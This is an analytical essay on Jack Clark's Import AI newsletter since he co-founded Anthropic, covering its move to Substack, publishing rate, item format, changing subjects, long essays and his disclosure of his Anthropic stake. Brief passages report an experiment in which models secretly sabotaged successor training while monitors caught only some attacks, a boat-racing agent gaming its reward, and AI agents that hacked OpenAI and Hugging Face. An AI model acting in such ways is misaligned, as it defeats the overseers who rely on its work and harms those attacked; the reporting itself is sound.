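# Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI since he co-founded Anthropic

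## From OpenAI to Anthropic, and from jack-clark.net to Substack

Import AI is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy that Jack Clark has written since 2016. It is free and comes out in numbered issues, usually on Mondays. A typical issue summarises several new papers, products or policy events, explains why Clark thinks each one matters, and ends with a short science fiction story. Clark worked from 2016 to 2020 at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Most weeks since then, the newsletter has covered research by other leading AI companies.

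Clark came to AI through journalism. At The Register, a technology news site, he covered distributed systems, the software that lets many computers work as one. He then moved to Bloomberg, where he was, in his words on the newsletter's current "about" page, "the world's only neural network reporter". OpenAI hired him in 2016 to work on strategy and communications, and he rose to policy director. He published the newsletter throughout his time there. *Jack Clark*, a three-sentence biography from those years by the technology publisher O'Reilly, includes one sentence about Import AI.

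By the end of 2020 Clark had published 229 issues. Matthew van der Merwe contributed a section on AI policy, which Clark edited lightly. The newsletter had also drawn attention at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had by then given $132 million to research on AI risk. In a post about the foundation's grants, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, included Import AI in a list of governance work that he believed had improved the odds of a good outcome from very powerful AI. Van der Merwe reported this with some pride in *Import AI 230*, the first issue of 2021.

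### Two notices to readers

In issue 230, published on 4 January 2021, Clark told readers that he had left OpenAI. The notice appeared between an item on Boston Dynamics' dancing robots and one on a funding round for Graphcore, a chip company. He wrote that he had left "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. He added that Import AI had "always been a personal project" and would continue, as would his research on how to assess AI systems, his policy work for various organisations, and the AI Index, a yearly Stanford University report on AI progress that he co-chaired.

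Clark named the new venture 21 weeks later, on 31 May 2021. In *Import AI 251*, he wrote that he had left OpenAI in December 2020 and had co-founded Anthropic, "a new AI safety and research company", with some of his "most treasured colleagues and collaborators". He also briefly invited job applications. The news again appeared in the middle of the issue, between items on a Facebook tool for testing language models and a South Korean counterpart to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Readers could not have known from the January notice that Clark's next employer would be an AI developer competing with the laboratories he covered.

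Clark appears to own Import AI personally, since the copyright line on his Substack front page is in his name, not Anthropic's. The newsletter is about five years older than the company. Clark was also keeping his roles apart before Anthropic existed. A journalist whose article links to Import AI's *About* page on jack-clark.net identified him as OpenAI's policy director but "speaking in a personal capacity".

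The newsletter's purpose is harder to separate from Clark's job. On that same page, he sets out to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to large numbers of people and to close what he calls information asymmetries. In issue 251, he wanted Anthropic's recruits to help "increase the amount of information governments have" about AI. The two aims are nearly the same. Even if nobody at Anthropic commissions Import AI, readers can still expect it to serve the goals that led Clark to join the company.

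Clark was Anthropic's head of policy until March 2026, when he became head of public benefit and took charge of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank on how the most advanced AI affects society. He was also a founding member of the AI Index, where he remained until 2024, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. At the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, he co-chaired a project to classify AI systems. In his career summary on Substack, he describes Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company" and OpenAI as "an AI deployment company", although both do research and sell access to their models.

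### From website to platform

Until early 2023, Clark sent Import AI out by email and posted each issue on his website, jack-clark.net. He then moved it to Substack, which hosts newsletters, delivers them by email and collects payments from subscribers. He told visitors to the old site about the move at the top of its copy of *Import AI 320*, which he posted on 15 March: "Note: Import AI now publishes via Substack; read and subscribe here" (Clark, 2023). The site's copies of the previous three issues have no such note.

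The first issue of *Import AI* on Substack was most likely 319, or possibly 320, which places the move in the first half of March 2023. Clark (2023) posted *Import AI 319* to the old site on Monday 6 March. The Substack existed by the next day, when Michael Spencer, a newsletter writer, posted on Twitter that Clark had "finally made a Substack"; the post survives in upcarta's *Import AI*, a page on a site that collects recommendations. Reletter's *Import AI*, an entry in a directory of newsletters, lists a total of 137 issues on Substack at a time when the newest was number 454. If all 137 were numbered issues, the first would be 318. If one or two were other posts, such as a welcome message, the first would be 319 or 320. A news article that quoted issue 319 as something Clark "wrote in his newsletter on Monday" still linked to jack-clark.net.

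Clark gave no reason in his one-line note. He comes closest to giving one on the Substack "about" page, where he writes that he wants to take a "next step" and produce "more and different forms of analysis for paid subscribers". He calls this plan an experiment.

Clark repeated the note on the old site a week later, in *Import AI 321* (2023), but left it out of *Import AI 322* (2023) the week after. By 22 January 2024 he had changed the wording. Import AI "publishes first on Substack", wrote Clark (2024) in *Import AI 357*, and he used the same line above *Import AI 367* later that year. The dates of issue 321 are consistent with this order. upcarta's *Import AI 321* (2023) dates it to Monday 20 March, and the copy on jack-clark.net is from the Tuesday. Both versions open with the same item, but the one on Import AI's Substack also has a subtitle, a welcome message and readers' comments.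 By October 2025 Clark was copying the welcome message to the old site too. *Import AI 431* (2025) begins with it there, including the words "Subscribe now" from Substack's button.

Jack-clark.net is now a complete and current mirror of the newsletter. In late November 2026, the newest issue there was *Import AI 482*, posted in full. The site is also where readers can find the issues from before the move, including the two notices about OpenAI and Anthropic. Clark has also used it for work outside the numbered series. In 2024 he posted a short essay there on what it costs to train a model large enough to fall under American or European reporting rules, and pointed to it from issue 367. Readers can follow Import AI on the site without an account on any platform.

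### What paying readers get

On the Substack "about" page, Clark offers paying subscribers the ability to comment on posts and early access to special essays and analysis. He adds that he means to "waterfall (some of)" this material into the public domain afterwards, so a few pieces may remain exclusive to paying subscribers.

Little of this is visible in the newsletter as it stands. Reletter classes Import AI as having "only free issues", and the essays are free too. Issue 431 consisted of one essay, the text of a speech, under the label Import A-Idea, which Clark uses for an occasional series of longer pieces. It went up on jack-clark.net and Substack on the same day, Monday 13 October 2025. The 2024 essay on training costs was also open to anyone. Paying readers may have seen some essays earlier, since an early release by email would leave no trace on a public page. But the benefit Clark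 advertised in an issue was commenting. In March 2023 he asked readers of issue 321 to subscribe if they wanted to support the newsletter "(and comment on posts!)".

By October 2025 the welcome message no longer mentioned comments and only asked for support. Clark still made that request in issue 481, in November 2026, but dropped it in issue 482 and kept the button. Paid subscribers get so little extra that a subscription is mostly a donation, and the experiment in paid analysis seems to have stayed small.

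### How often it appears

Clark describes Import AI as weekly. He numbers the issues in sequence, so readers can easily check this by comparing the difference between two issue numbers with the number of weeks between those issues.

| From | To | Issues | Weeks | Issues per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 (4 January 2021) | 251 (31 May 2021) | 21 | 21 | 1.00 |
| 251 (31 May 2021) | 296 (11 July 2022) | 45 | 58 | 0.78 |
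| 296 (11 July 2022) | 319 (6 March 2023) | 23 | 34 | 0.68 |
| 319 (6 March 2023) | 357 (22 January 2024) | 38 | 46 | 0.83 |
| 357 (22 January 2024) | 417 (23 June 2025) | 60 | 74 | 0.81 |
| 417 (23 June 2025) | 431 (13 October 2025) | 14 | 16 | 0.88 |
| 431 (13 October 2025) | 477 (19 October 2026) | 46 | 53 | 0.87 |
| **230 (4 January 2021)** | **477 (19 October 2026)** | **247** | **302** | **0.82** |

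Over the whole period, Clark published an issue in about four weeks out of five, leaving 55 weeks without one, or nine to ten a year. He missed none in the first five months of 2021, while he and his colleagues were setting up Anthropic. The pace fell after the company was announced. It was lowest between issue 296 of Import AI (2022) and the move to Substack, a period in which an issue came out in about two weeks of every three. The pace recovered after the move, but the numbers alone do not show whether Substack was a cause. Clark had also just begun to ask for money, which could explain a faster pace. His new role in March 2026 did not slow him down much, and the year that includes it is one of the steadier periods in the table.

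Averages like these don't show whether Clark took one long break or several single weeks off. He published on twelve Mondays in a row from issue 417 of Import AI (2025), on 23 June, to issue 428, on 8 September. He then published only three issues in the next five weeks. The last was issue 431, which contains the speech, and both missed weeks came just before it. Clark doesn't mention them in the issue's opening.

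Clark has been more willing to explain short issues than missed ones. He told readers that issue 453 was shorter than usual because he had spent part of the week at the 2026 Bilderberg conference, a private annual meeting of politicians, executives and academics. The latest issues have kept to the weekly schedule. Clark had posted issue 482 by 24 November 2026, five weeks after issue 477.

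## What an issue contains, and how its length and subjects have changed

### How an item is built

An ordinary issue is a series of items followed by a story. Clark has structured the items in much the same way since 2021, and the item on LLaMA in issue 319 (March 2023) has all the usual parts. LLaMA was a family of language models from Meta, which Clark calls Facebook. Meta gave the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to people who filled in an access form. Shortly afterwards, somebody posted the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

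The headline is that Facebook "half-releases some very good language models". A subheading follows in italics, between ellipses. Clark tends to use it for a joke or his conclusion, and here he warns that "the proliferation will continue until AI policy goes through vast changes". He then explains what the company did and how well it worked. The models had 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, a measure of size. Meta had trained them on over a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, compared with hundreds of billions for GPT-3. The largest ones matched or slightly beat PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on reasoning tests. They did less well on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

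The "Why this matters" section follows the results. Clark writes that many people in AI policy want to limit how many powerful models are in circulation, because nobody fully knows what a new one can do and somebody may discover a dangerous use. Meta had shortened the time between a capability's invention and its spread across the open internet. Clark calls this a kind of "race to the bottom" but doesn't say it is necessarily bad, and he expects people to do a lot of good science with LLaMA. The item ends with a link to Meta's paper.

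In the same passage, Clark offered at the end of February to bet readers $100 that the weights would be on a torrent service within six months. They were there by early March, before he published, but he left the bet in and added a note that starts with "haha".

He returned to the subject in issue 320. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, had reported that two of the leaked models could run on a MacBook, and the whole set was a 240-gigabyte download. Clark called the leak a "lab leak for AI" and thought that once models run on laptops, it is basically "game over" for attempts to control them. He said the consequences were not yet clear. Items often continue earlier ones in this way, with the old issue number in brackets, so a regular reader can follow one subject for years.

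Some items are much simpler, such as the one on Boston Dynamics' dancing robots in issue 230, which is two sentences and a link. The biggest change is in the "Why this matters" passages, whose titles now give someone skimming the newsletter Clark's opinion along with the news. In 2021 the passages had only the "Why this matters" label. By 2023 Clark was giving some of them their own titles, and in issues 481 and 482 all nine have one, such as "lights out science" or "fuel for the physical world".

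### Stories and guests

Tech Tales, the closing story, is usually a few hundred words long. In issue 319's story, the Moon is made of gold. Its value depends on a single owner keeping everybody else away, and a movement eventually forms to destroy it. Clark follows each story with a list of things that inspired it. The list for this story includes the race to build very powerful AI and a policy conference where he scribbled the central image on a notepad. The story is about the danger of a single owner controlling something powerful, whereas the LLaMA item in the same issue is about powerful models that nobody controls.

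Clark likes to model his stories on other kinds of writing. Issue 251 has a mock research abstract about a robot that recognises itself in mirrors, and issue 410 has a magazine interview with people who clear rogue AI programs out of company networks. The interview was partly inspired by a friend's job killing termites. Several stories also share a setting. The "Sentience Accords", a set of rules on thinking machines, appear in issues 320, 476 and 482, and four of the stories from autumn 2026 mention "the Uplift", a period of very rapid change around 2030.

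Clark also published other writers in 2021. Matthew van der Merwe's policy section in issue 230 covered Open Philanthropy's grants and a long yearly review of AI safety research. Issue 251 had no guest. Later that year, in *Import AI 269*, Clark introduced "AI Ethics, with Abhishek Gupta" as an experiment and asked for feedback. Gupta, of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarised a paper by Charlotte Stix on whether governments need new institutions to oversee AI. Clark edited the piece and added a note calling Stix a "friend of Import AI".

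None of the issues examined here from March 2023 onwards has a guest section. Clark's notices about his other work have also become rarer. Issue 251 included a request for comments on his OECD project, and issue 269 advertised contract work at the AI Index for at least $100 an hour. The November 2026 issues contain nothing similar.

### Length

The table covers seven issues. Word counts are approximate and include everything in the issue. Guest pieces and notices count as items. Essays and Tech Tales do not, and they are also left out of the last column.

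| Issue | Date | Words | Items | Words per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | January 2021 | 1,800 | 8 | 200 |
| 251 | May 2021 | 2,200 | 7 | 250 |
| 269 | Autumn 2021 | 2,000 | 7 | 250 |
| 319 | March 2023 | 2,200 | 5 | 350 |
| 320 | March 2023 | 3,600 | 7 | 400 |
| 410 | April 2025 | 3,500 | 5 | 350 |
| 482 | November 2026 | 2,300 | 4 | 400 |

Issues have not grown much longer. Issue 410 is long because it contains an essay of about 1,300 words, and without the essay it would be the same length as issue 251. Issues 319 and 320, published nine days apart, differ in length more than the issues of 2021 and 2026 do. The four issues before 482 are in the same range, with roughly 2,100 to 2,700 words and four or five items each.

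The items have become fewer and longer. Clark now writes 350 to 400 words about a paper, up from 200 to 250 in 2021. The sample has no issue from 2022 or 2024, so the change could have happened at any time between late 2021 and March 2023. Most of the added text describes methods and results. In issue 230, Clark covered a major language test with a few scores and a short comment. In issue 481, he listed the 14 tasks and 16 acts of sabotage in one experiment and reported how often each kind of monitor detected the sabotage.

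Besides the Bilderberg issue, Clark has explained why issue 387 was short, saying he preferred keeping the weekly rhythm to saving up items for a full issue. In November 2025, in *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) explained that he was on parental leave from Anthropic and warned of gaps in the coming months. He still published 20 issues in the next 24 weeks, close to his normal rate.

### From facial recognition to AI that builds AI

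In 2021 the typical item was about a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) or a training dataset. Clark reported in issue 230 that Google had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, by 90 to 89.8. The test was less than two years old, and he worried that without harder ones nobody could say what further progress meant. A few months later he told readers he wrote so much about benchmarks because they were "the key to understanding where we are with AI development". That later issue opened with Alibaba's work on recognising up to 100 million faces and also covered artificial fingerprints. Issue 269 covered computer-generated faces from Microsoft and a set of photographs for spotting debris on runways.

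Headlines from 2022 are more varied. *Import AI 289* led with the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture in the name of the AI system that made it. *Import AI 299* covered a Chinese language model and new Nvidia software that made training large models up to 30% faster.

By March 2023 language models were the main subject, and Clark had become interested in who could get access to them. Issue 320 covered the LLaMA leak and OpenChatKit, an open imitation of ChatGPT. OpenChatKit's makers had fine-tuned the model on computers scattered across the internet, at 93% of the speed of a data-centre network. Clark pointed out that AI rules are harder to apply to scattered computers than to one big data centre.

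This was an early example of distributed training, which became one of the newsletter's main subjects in 2024 and 2025. Issue 367 opened with a Google method for training one model at many distant sites. A year later, Clark (2025) opened *Import AI 409* with Prime Intellect, a start-up training a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and the next issue reported a $50 million investment in Nous, another company in the field. Many proposals for regulating AI depend on governments being able to find the few places where a powerful model can be trained, but there may be no such places if distributed training works at the largest scale.

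Chinese companies matter to Clark for a similar reason, because American limits on chip exports are an attempt to hold them back. Issue 382 had an item about China getting advice on chips from language models. Issue 409 covered a model that Huawei trained on more than 8,000 of its own chips, and in issue 421 Clark called Kimi 2 "a great Chinese open weight model". Dangerous AI abilities were also becoming a regular subject. Issue 410 reported a test of practical virology in which OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while experts answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%.

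Much of the newsletter in 2026 has been about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Import AI 467* opened with a prototype computer virus that uses open-weight models to choose its next victims and runs those models on the machines it has already infected. The biggest subject is agents that work on AI itself. This is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) began with 23 policy ideas for RSI from IFP, a think tank. In issue 478 Clark described a coding model that one researcher at the start-up Mirendil had built in three and a half months, a job that by his estimate would have needed ten or more people a year earlier.

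Issue 481 has the most worrying of these items. Researchers at Scale AI gave leading models an ordinary job in the training of a successor and told them to secretly sabotage it. The models succeeded in 180 of 374 attempts. Monitors set to a 2% false alarm rate caught between 56% and 81% of the successful attacks.

Seven of the 22 items in issues 478 to 482 are about AI building AI or refer to the "singularity", a period when progress becomes too fast for people to follow. Clark also raises this theme when discussing papers on different subjects. In issue 480, he described a Meta sensor glove that records hand movements, and imagined an escaped AI system paying people to wear it.

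Clark still covers the old subjects. Three of the four items in issue 482 are about a new benchmark or dataset, one of them a set of 105,263 samples for spotting drones from the air. But the tests now measure very different abilities. In one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an AI agent has to design its own experiments and notice when its simulator is wrong. Clark also still likes odd papers, such as one in issue 481 on measuring cucumbers with cheap computers. He included it partly for its "accidental poetry" and partly because it shows what everyday AI looks like.

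### The essays

Since 2024 Clark has published more long essays. The first two discussed here each appeared alongside ordinary items. Of the four later ones, in issues 431, 455, 458 and 477, three filled the whole issue and one shared it only with a story. The essays in issues 431 ("Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"), 458 (an Oxford lecture) and 477 (the IMF lecture) began as talks. The essays in issues 410 and 431 are labelled Import A-Idea, but those in 375, 455 and 477 are not.

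In 2019 OpenAI, where Clark then worked, announced the language model GPT-2, warned that people might misuse it, and at first released only part of it. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) looked back at the warnings and found that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and so far with less effect than he and his colleagues had feared. They had missed what was probably the most disruptive use, the mass production of poor writing for money. He also suspected that holding GPT-2 back had provoked other people into copying it.

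Clark concluded that people in AI policy can often foresee what will happen, but not when or how badly, which is a problem for anyone who wants laws now against a future danger. He argued that power given to a government is hard to take back, and he had come to disagree with proposals to license AI developers, restrict open models or halt development worldwide. He still wanted governments to measure what AI systems can do. Part of his case was that, even on cautious figures, the cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from $100,000 to $500 in five years, and he thought it impossible to control a technology that gets cheaper so fast. This argument is convincing for a model of fixed ability but weaker for the newest models, which remain expensive, and a delay of a few years might be worthwhile.

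In the same issue Clark discussed an essay by Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who thinks fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are incoherent. Mueller argued that a machine that can do everything "makes no sense", that machines do not evolve, and that software cannot threaten humanity without physical power. Clark replied that companies with tens of billions of dollars were trying to build such a machine, that a model might learn to retrain itself, and that a program could copy itself between data centres. But he accepted that people who believe in AGI explain it badly and propose solutions that frighten people.

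In "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", from *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) wrote about people who go into AI policy because they fear the end of the world. He asked the reader to imagine being a senior official who is already dealing with a land war, inflation and terrorist plots when a worried young researcher says that "something akin to god" will arrive in two years.

Clark goes through the official's options. Export controls anger an industry and other countries. A new government institute takes scarce staff from other work. Voluntary agreements mean negotiating with companies that know far more about the technology, and new laws use up political favours and bring years of criticism. An official who did all of this would have prevented or delayed a disaster that few people expected, and the researcher would come back to say that it had only gained time. Clark, who a year earlier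 had feared that governments would do too much, explains why they find it hard to do anything but makes no recommendation.

**AI systems that build themselves.** In *Import AI 455*, published in May 2026, Clark (2026) estimated a chance of about 60% that an AI system would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. His estimate for 2027 was 30%. He begins by arguing that most AI research is engineering, in which people make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI systems are now very good at engineering, he says, so they could do most of this work even if they never had a brilliant idea.

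The evidence comes mainly from benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. This rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Humans were still ahead in a test of improving small language models, scoring 51% against 25% to 28% for AI systems. Clark admits that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. The trend can make up for flaws specific to each test, but not for the flaw they share, which is that they measure work a computer can score. Choosing a good research question is not that kind of work, and Clark said he did not expect full automation in 2027 because AI systems lacked creativity.

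Clark worries most about alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and each generation of AI systems trains the next, accuracy falls to 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500, assuming nobody corrects the errors along the way. He also expects companies with very few human workers and arguments over who gets scarce computing power.

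Clark changed his forecast five months later. In issue 476 he reported on TasteVal, a test of how well a model designs experiments and learns from the results, in which Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts. This result and the year's advances in mathematics persuaded him that full RSI was now more likely to become possible in 2027. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had previously expected language models to be misused sooner than they were. In issue 320 he had defended forecasts with dates as "falsifiable and quite helpful".

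The essay is also the clearest case of Clark using the newsletter as research material. He cites eight earlier issues in it by number. Clark (2026) explained in *Import AI 458* that he had asked an AI system to search his archive for everything he had written about the automation of AI research, then graph the data. Having years of short items to draw on as evidence may be one reason the essays have become more frequent.

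Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 and published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He told an audience of economists, bankers and officials that the singularity had begun. He said the best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, had risen from 2% to 94% in about two years. In a new test of theoretical physics, a model had correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems, and some of its answers had seemed wrong only because the experts had made mistakes.

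He based an economic argument on this. Growth depends on new ideas, which have been getting harder to find even as countries employ more researchers. The world has about ten million scientists. If each could direct hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, discoveries would come much faster, and laboratories, robots and ways to test new drugs would be in short supply. Clark urged countries to build these now. In one scenario he and his colleagues modelled, US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030, but only if AI can do a broad range of tasks alone and businesses adopt it quickly. He also called for rules for AI companies and slower, more deliberate development of the technology.

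Whether the singularity has begun depends on what the word means. Clark quoted the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described progress driven by greater-than-human intelligence. In issue 480, Clark used a looser definition: a period when discoveries arrive faster than people can make sense of them. Enough machine-made proofs could meet his definition even if no system were generally more intelligent than people, so his claim is less extreme than it sounds.

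In the introduction to issue 477, Clark promised to write more about the risks in coming issues. The next five issues followed the usual format and covered the risks in separate items, such as one on the sabotage experiment in issue 481.

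## How Clark writes about Anthropic and its competitors

Clark reviews the work of Anthropic's competitors while owning a founder's stake in the company and holding a senior post there. Forbes put his wealth at $21.3 billion in November 2026. The conflict of interest extends to his writing about limits on chip exports, which hold back Chinese competitors, and restrictions on open-weight models, which would remove free alternatives to Claude.

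Many newspapers have rules on conflicts of interest, such as barring reporters from covering companies whose shares they own. Clark appears to have published none. He says on his Substack "about" page that he co-founded Anthropic, but doesn't explain how he decides what to write about the company or when to mention his job.

### What he discloses

Clark mostly discloses his position when he is writing about himself. In issue 320, when discussing a blog post against predicting when AGI will arrive, he wrote that he worked "at a place that influences AI timelines (Anthropic)" and listed his newsletter and policy roles as further interests. The same issue also covered two Google models, the LLaMA leak and OpenChatKit, but he did not mention in any of those items that he worked for a competitor. In the OpenChatKit item, he contrasted volunteer developers with big centralised laboratories, which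 he listed as "DeepMind, OpenAI, et al", without naming Anthropic.

On the "about" page, Clark describes only Anthropic as doing research. OpenAI usually calls itself "an AI research and deployment company", which he shortens to "an AI deployment company". This small omission favours Anthropic on the page where new readers learn who he is.

Clark is frankest in the introduction to the IMF lecture in issue 477, where he calls himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, "a principle agent" behind it, and a translator between communities. He says he is trying "to be clear about my own culpability", a word few executives would choose and one that suggests there may be something to blame them for.

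Claude or Anthropic comes up in every issue from 474 to 482, but Clark states his connection to the company only in issue 477. A reader who subscribed after that issue would have seen test results for Claude in most of the next five without being told in any of them that Clark helps run the company that makes it.

### Where the newsletter and the company meet

Clark has used Import AI to recruit for Anthropic. In issue 251, he sought technical people to measure the company's systems and work on policy, and invited anyone with a "particularly crazy high-impact idea re AI policy" to email him. Two items earlier, he had urged employees of large technology companies to comment on an OECD report themselves rather than leave it to their lobbyists. He wanted some public knowledge about AI that "isn't totally defined by the private sector".

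A more recent connection between the newsletter and Anthropic is an event for readers. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) invited them to an evening in San Francisco on 14 September with the novelist Robin Sloan, the first of several planned conversations with fiction writers. He called it an "Import AI reader giveaway" and promised food and drinks. The registration link led to a page under Anthropic's name on an event-booking service, but he did not mention the company in the invitation or in issue 476, where he posted the recording and asked readers to suggest future guests. The registration page shows that the company's systems supported an event Clark presented as part of his newsletter, which he had called a personal project in 2021, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic paid for the evening.

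### Fifteen items compared

The table covers ten items about competitors and five passages about Anthropic or its models. The last column records whether Clark says in the item that he works at Anthropic or helped found it.

| Company | Issue and subject | Clark's verdict | Connection stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 321: GPT-4 | A form of political power that will cause a backlash | No, only his old job at OpenAI |
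| OpenAI | 421: research on why models turn "bad" | Useful, and may help make models safer | No |
| OpenAI | 471: Hugging Face incident | "Very scary" | No |
| OpenAI | 478: tests of its own security | A "nice post" on a very hard problem | No |
| Google | 320: speech recognition in over 100 languages | "An impressive achievement" | No |
| Google | 479: Genie 4, which generates virtual worlds | Fascinating but "quite janky" | No |
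| Meta | 320: LLaMA leak | A "lab leak" with unclear effects | No |
| Meta | 480: sensor glove | Cool, and useful to an escaped AI | No |
| Moonshot (China) | 421: Kimi K2 | Decent, a few months behind the US | No |
| Zhipu (China) | 474: AI used to speed up its own engineering | A sign of a wider trend | No |
| Anthropic | 431: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Excellent at coding, and frightening | Yes |
| Anthropic | 475: voluntary commitments by AI companies | Voters want more, and the gap is "inherently unstable" | No |
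| Anthropic | 476: Claude Opus 5.5 beats experts at designing experiments | Brings AI that builds itself closer | No |
| Anthropic | 477: its researchers' output of code | Evidence of rapid change | Yes |
| Anthropic | 480: unreleased model proves a quantum computing conjecture | A taste of the singularity | No |

Clark did not state his connection to Anthropic in any of the ten items about competitors. He stated it in two of the five passages about Anthropic, both from speeches. He praises and criticises Anthropic and competitors alike.

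The most awkward omission is in Clark's item on GPT-4, which doesn't mention that Anthropic launched Claude on the same day. Clark explained that he rarely wrote about OpenAI's releases because he used to work there and because they got so much publicity anyway. He then compared GPT-4 to an oil refinery owned by a vast corporation at the start of the oil age, and predicted a political reaction like the one that led to antitrust law. His main objection, that one private company controlled the model, also applied to Claude. Chao (2023), in the small newsletter *Chao-Down #42*, listed both launches along with a Google product and a $350 million investment in the start-up Adept. Clark covered GPT-4 and Adept but left out Claude and the Google product. He may have wanted to avoid advertising his own company, but he told readers about a job he had left more than two years earlier without mentioning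 his stake in a direct competitor.

In the item on Kimi K2, Clark mainly compared the Chinese model with Claude. K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, against 72.5 for Claude 4 Opus. It was slightly ahead of Anthropic on a science test (75.1 to 74.9) and slightly behind on a test of using software tools (66.1 to 67.6). Clark called SWE-bench, where Claude had its biggest lead, the best way to evaluate coding models. Still, he called K2 the most powerful open-weight model available, quoted enthusiastic users and included a link to the free download, which an executive trying to protect Claude's sales would probably have left out.

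In issue 471, Clark wrote about AI agents at OpenAI that had hacked both the company and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", because AI systems seemed to coordinate better and much faster than people. He could easily have used the incident to attack OpenAI, but he didn't blame its managers or suggest that Anthropic was any safer. He treated it as evidence about AI systems in general. However, he didn't discuss whether Claude might behave the same way, though he was unusually well placed to answer that question.

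Clark has been less kind to weaker Western developers of open-weight models. In two headlines in issue 476, he called new models from Reflection and Mistral "worse-than-Chinese", although he also described Mistral as Europe's best hope for an AI champion.

### What he leaves out

Clark usually covers Claude through tests run by other people. Issues 447, 457 and 474 to 482 contain no item devoted to Anthropic's own research. The closest is his discussion in *Import AI 457* of a paper with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities. They argued that safety research concentrates too much on preventing harm and too little on helping people live well. Clark liked the idea but found some of the criticisms of existing research "a bit weak".

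Those 11 issues also have no item on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. On 4 March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk, after a disagreement over conditions that Anthropic attached to the use of its products. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the decision would stop the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. But in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts, and that the company would go to court.

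In *Import AI 447*, which most likely came out in early March, Clark wrote about the economics of AGI and linked to his interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He may have covered the dispute in one of the next few issues. In issue 456, in May, he discussed a proposal for governments to acquire powers they might need in an AI crisis. He agreed with all the recommendations but objected to its authors' claim that the powers would be hard to abuse, arguing that a "sufficiently motivated government" tends to find a more forceful use for its powers than anyone intended. He did not say whether he was thinking of Anthropic.

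Fifteen items, mostly chosen because they are prominent or involve a major competitor, cannot show how often Clark discloses his connection to Anthropic across hundreds of issues. They also cannot show which stories he decided not to cover, where a conflict of interest would be hardest to see. But they are enough to rule out the claims that he always discloses his stake when it matters and that he consistently disparages Anthropic's competitors.

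### The dispute of October 2025

Clark's essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in issue 431, made his position a public issue. He had given it as a talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Clark begins with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find a real creature, while others spend "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade them that it is only a tool.

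Clark calls AI a creature because developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and do not fully understand the result. His example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before. It was very good at coding, but testing also showed a jump in "situational awareness", meaning the model sometimes acted as if it knew it was a tool. Clark says in a preamble that his argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. He finds it frightening enough that nobody can fully explain or predict what they do.

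The optimism in the title is about how far the technology will go. Clark describes himself as a natural sceptic who spent ten years watching more computing power produce new abilities, and he no longer sees any technical obstacle. He also believes people can make AI systems safe, but isn't certain they will.

He illustrates the fear with an experiment that he and Dario Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016. They had trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It never finished the race, because it could score more by driving in circles, hitting the same targets and repeatedly catching fire. Clark thinks a language model trained to be "helpful" has the same problem, since the reward only roughly matches what people want. AI tools were also starting to write parts of the software for their successors, so a system with the wrong goals might one day influence the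 design of the next one.

Clark's policy proposals are modest by comparison. He wants AI companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the wider public. He also wants the public to demand information, and tells people who are anxious about jobs to "force us to share economic data." He suggests requiring companies to monitor harm to children and mental health, and to publish details about misaligned systems. He expects a crisis and wants transparency rules in place beforehand.

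On 14 October, the day after Clark published the essay, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser, quoted Clark's post about it on X. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), a Bloomberg report, also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was claiming that Anthropic was frightening state governments into passing rules that would hurt smaller AI companies. Anthropic had recently supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information.

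The essay was probably more the trigger for the attack than its underlying cause. Lee (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks's frustration had been building for months.

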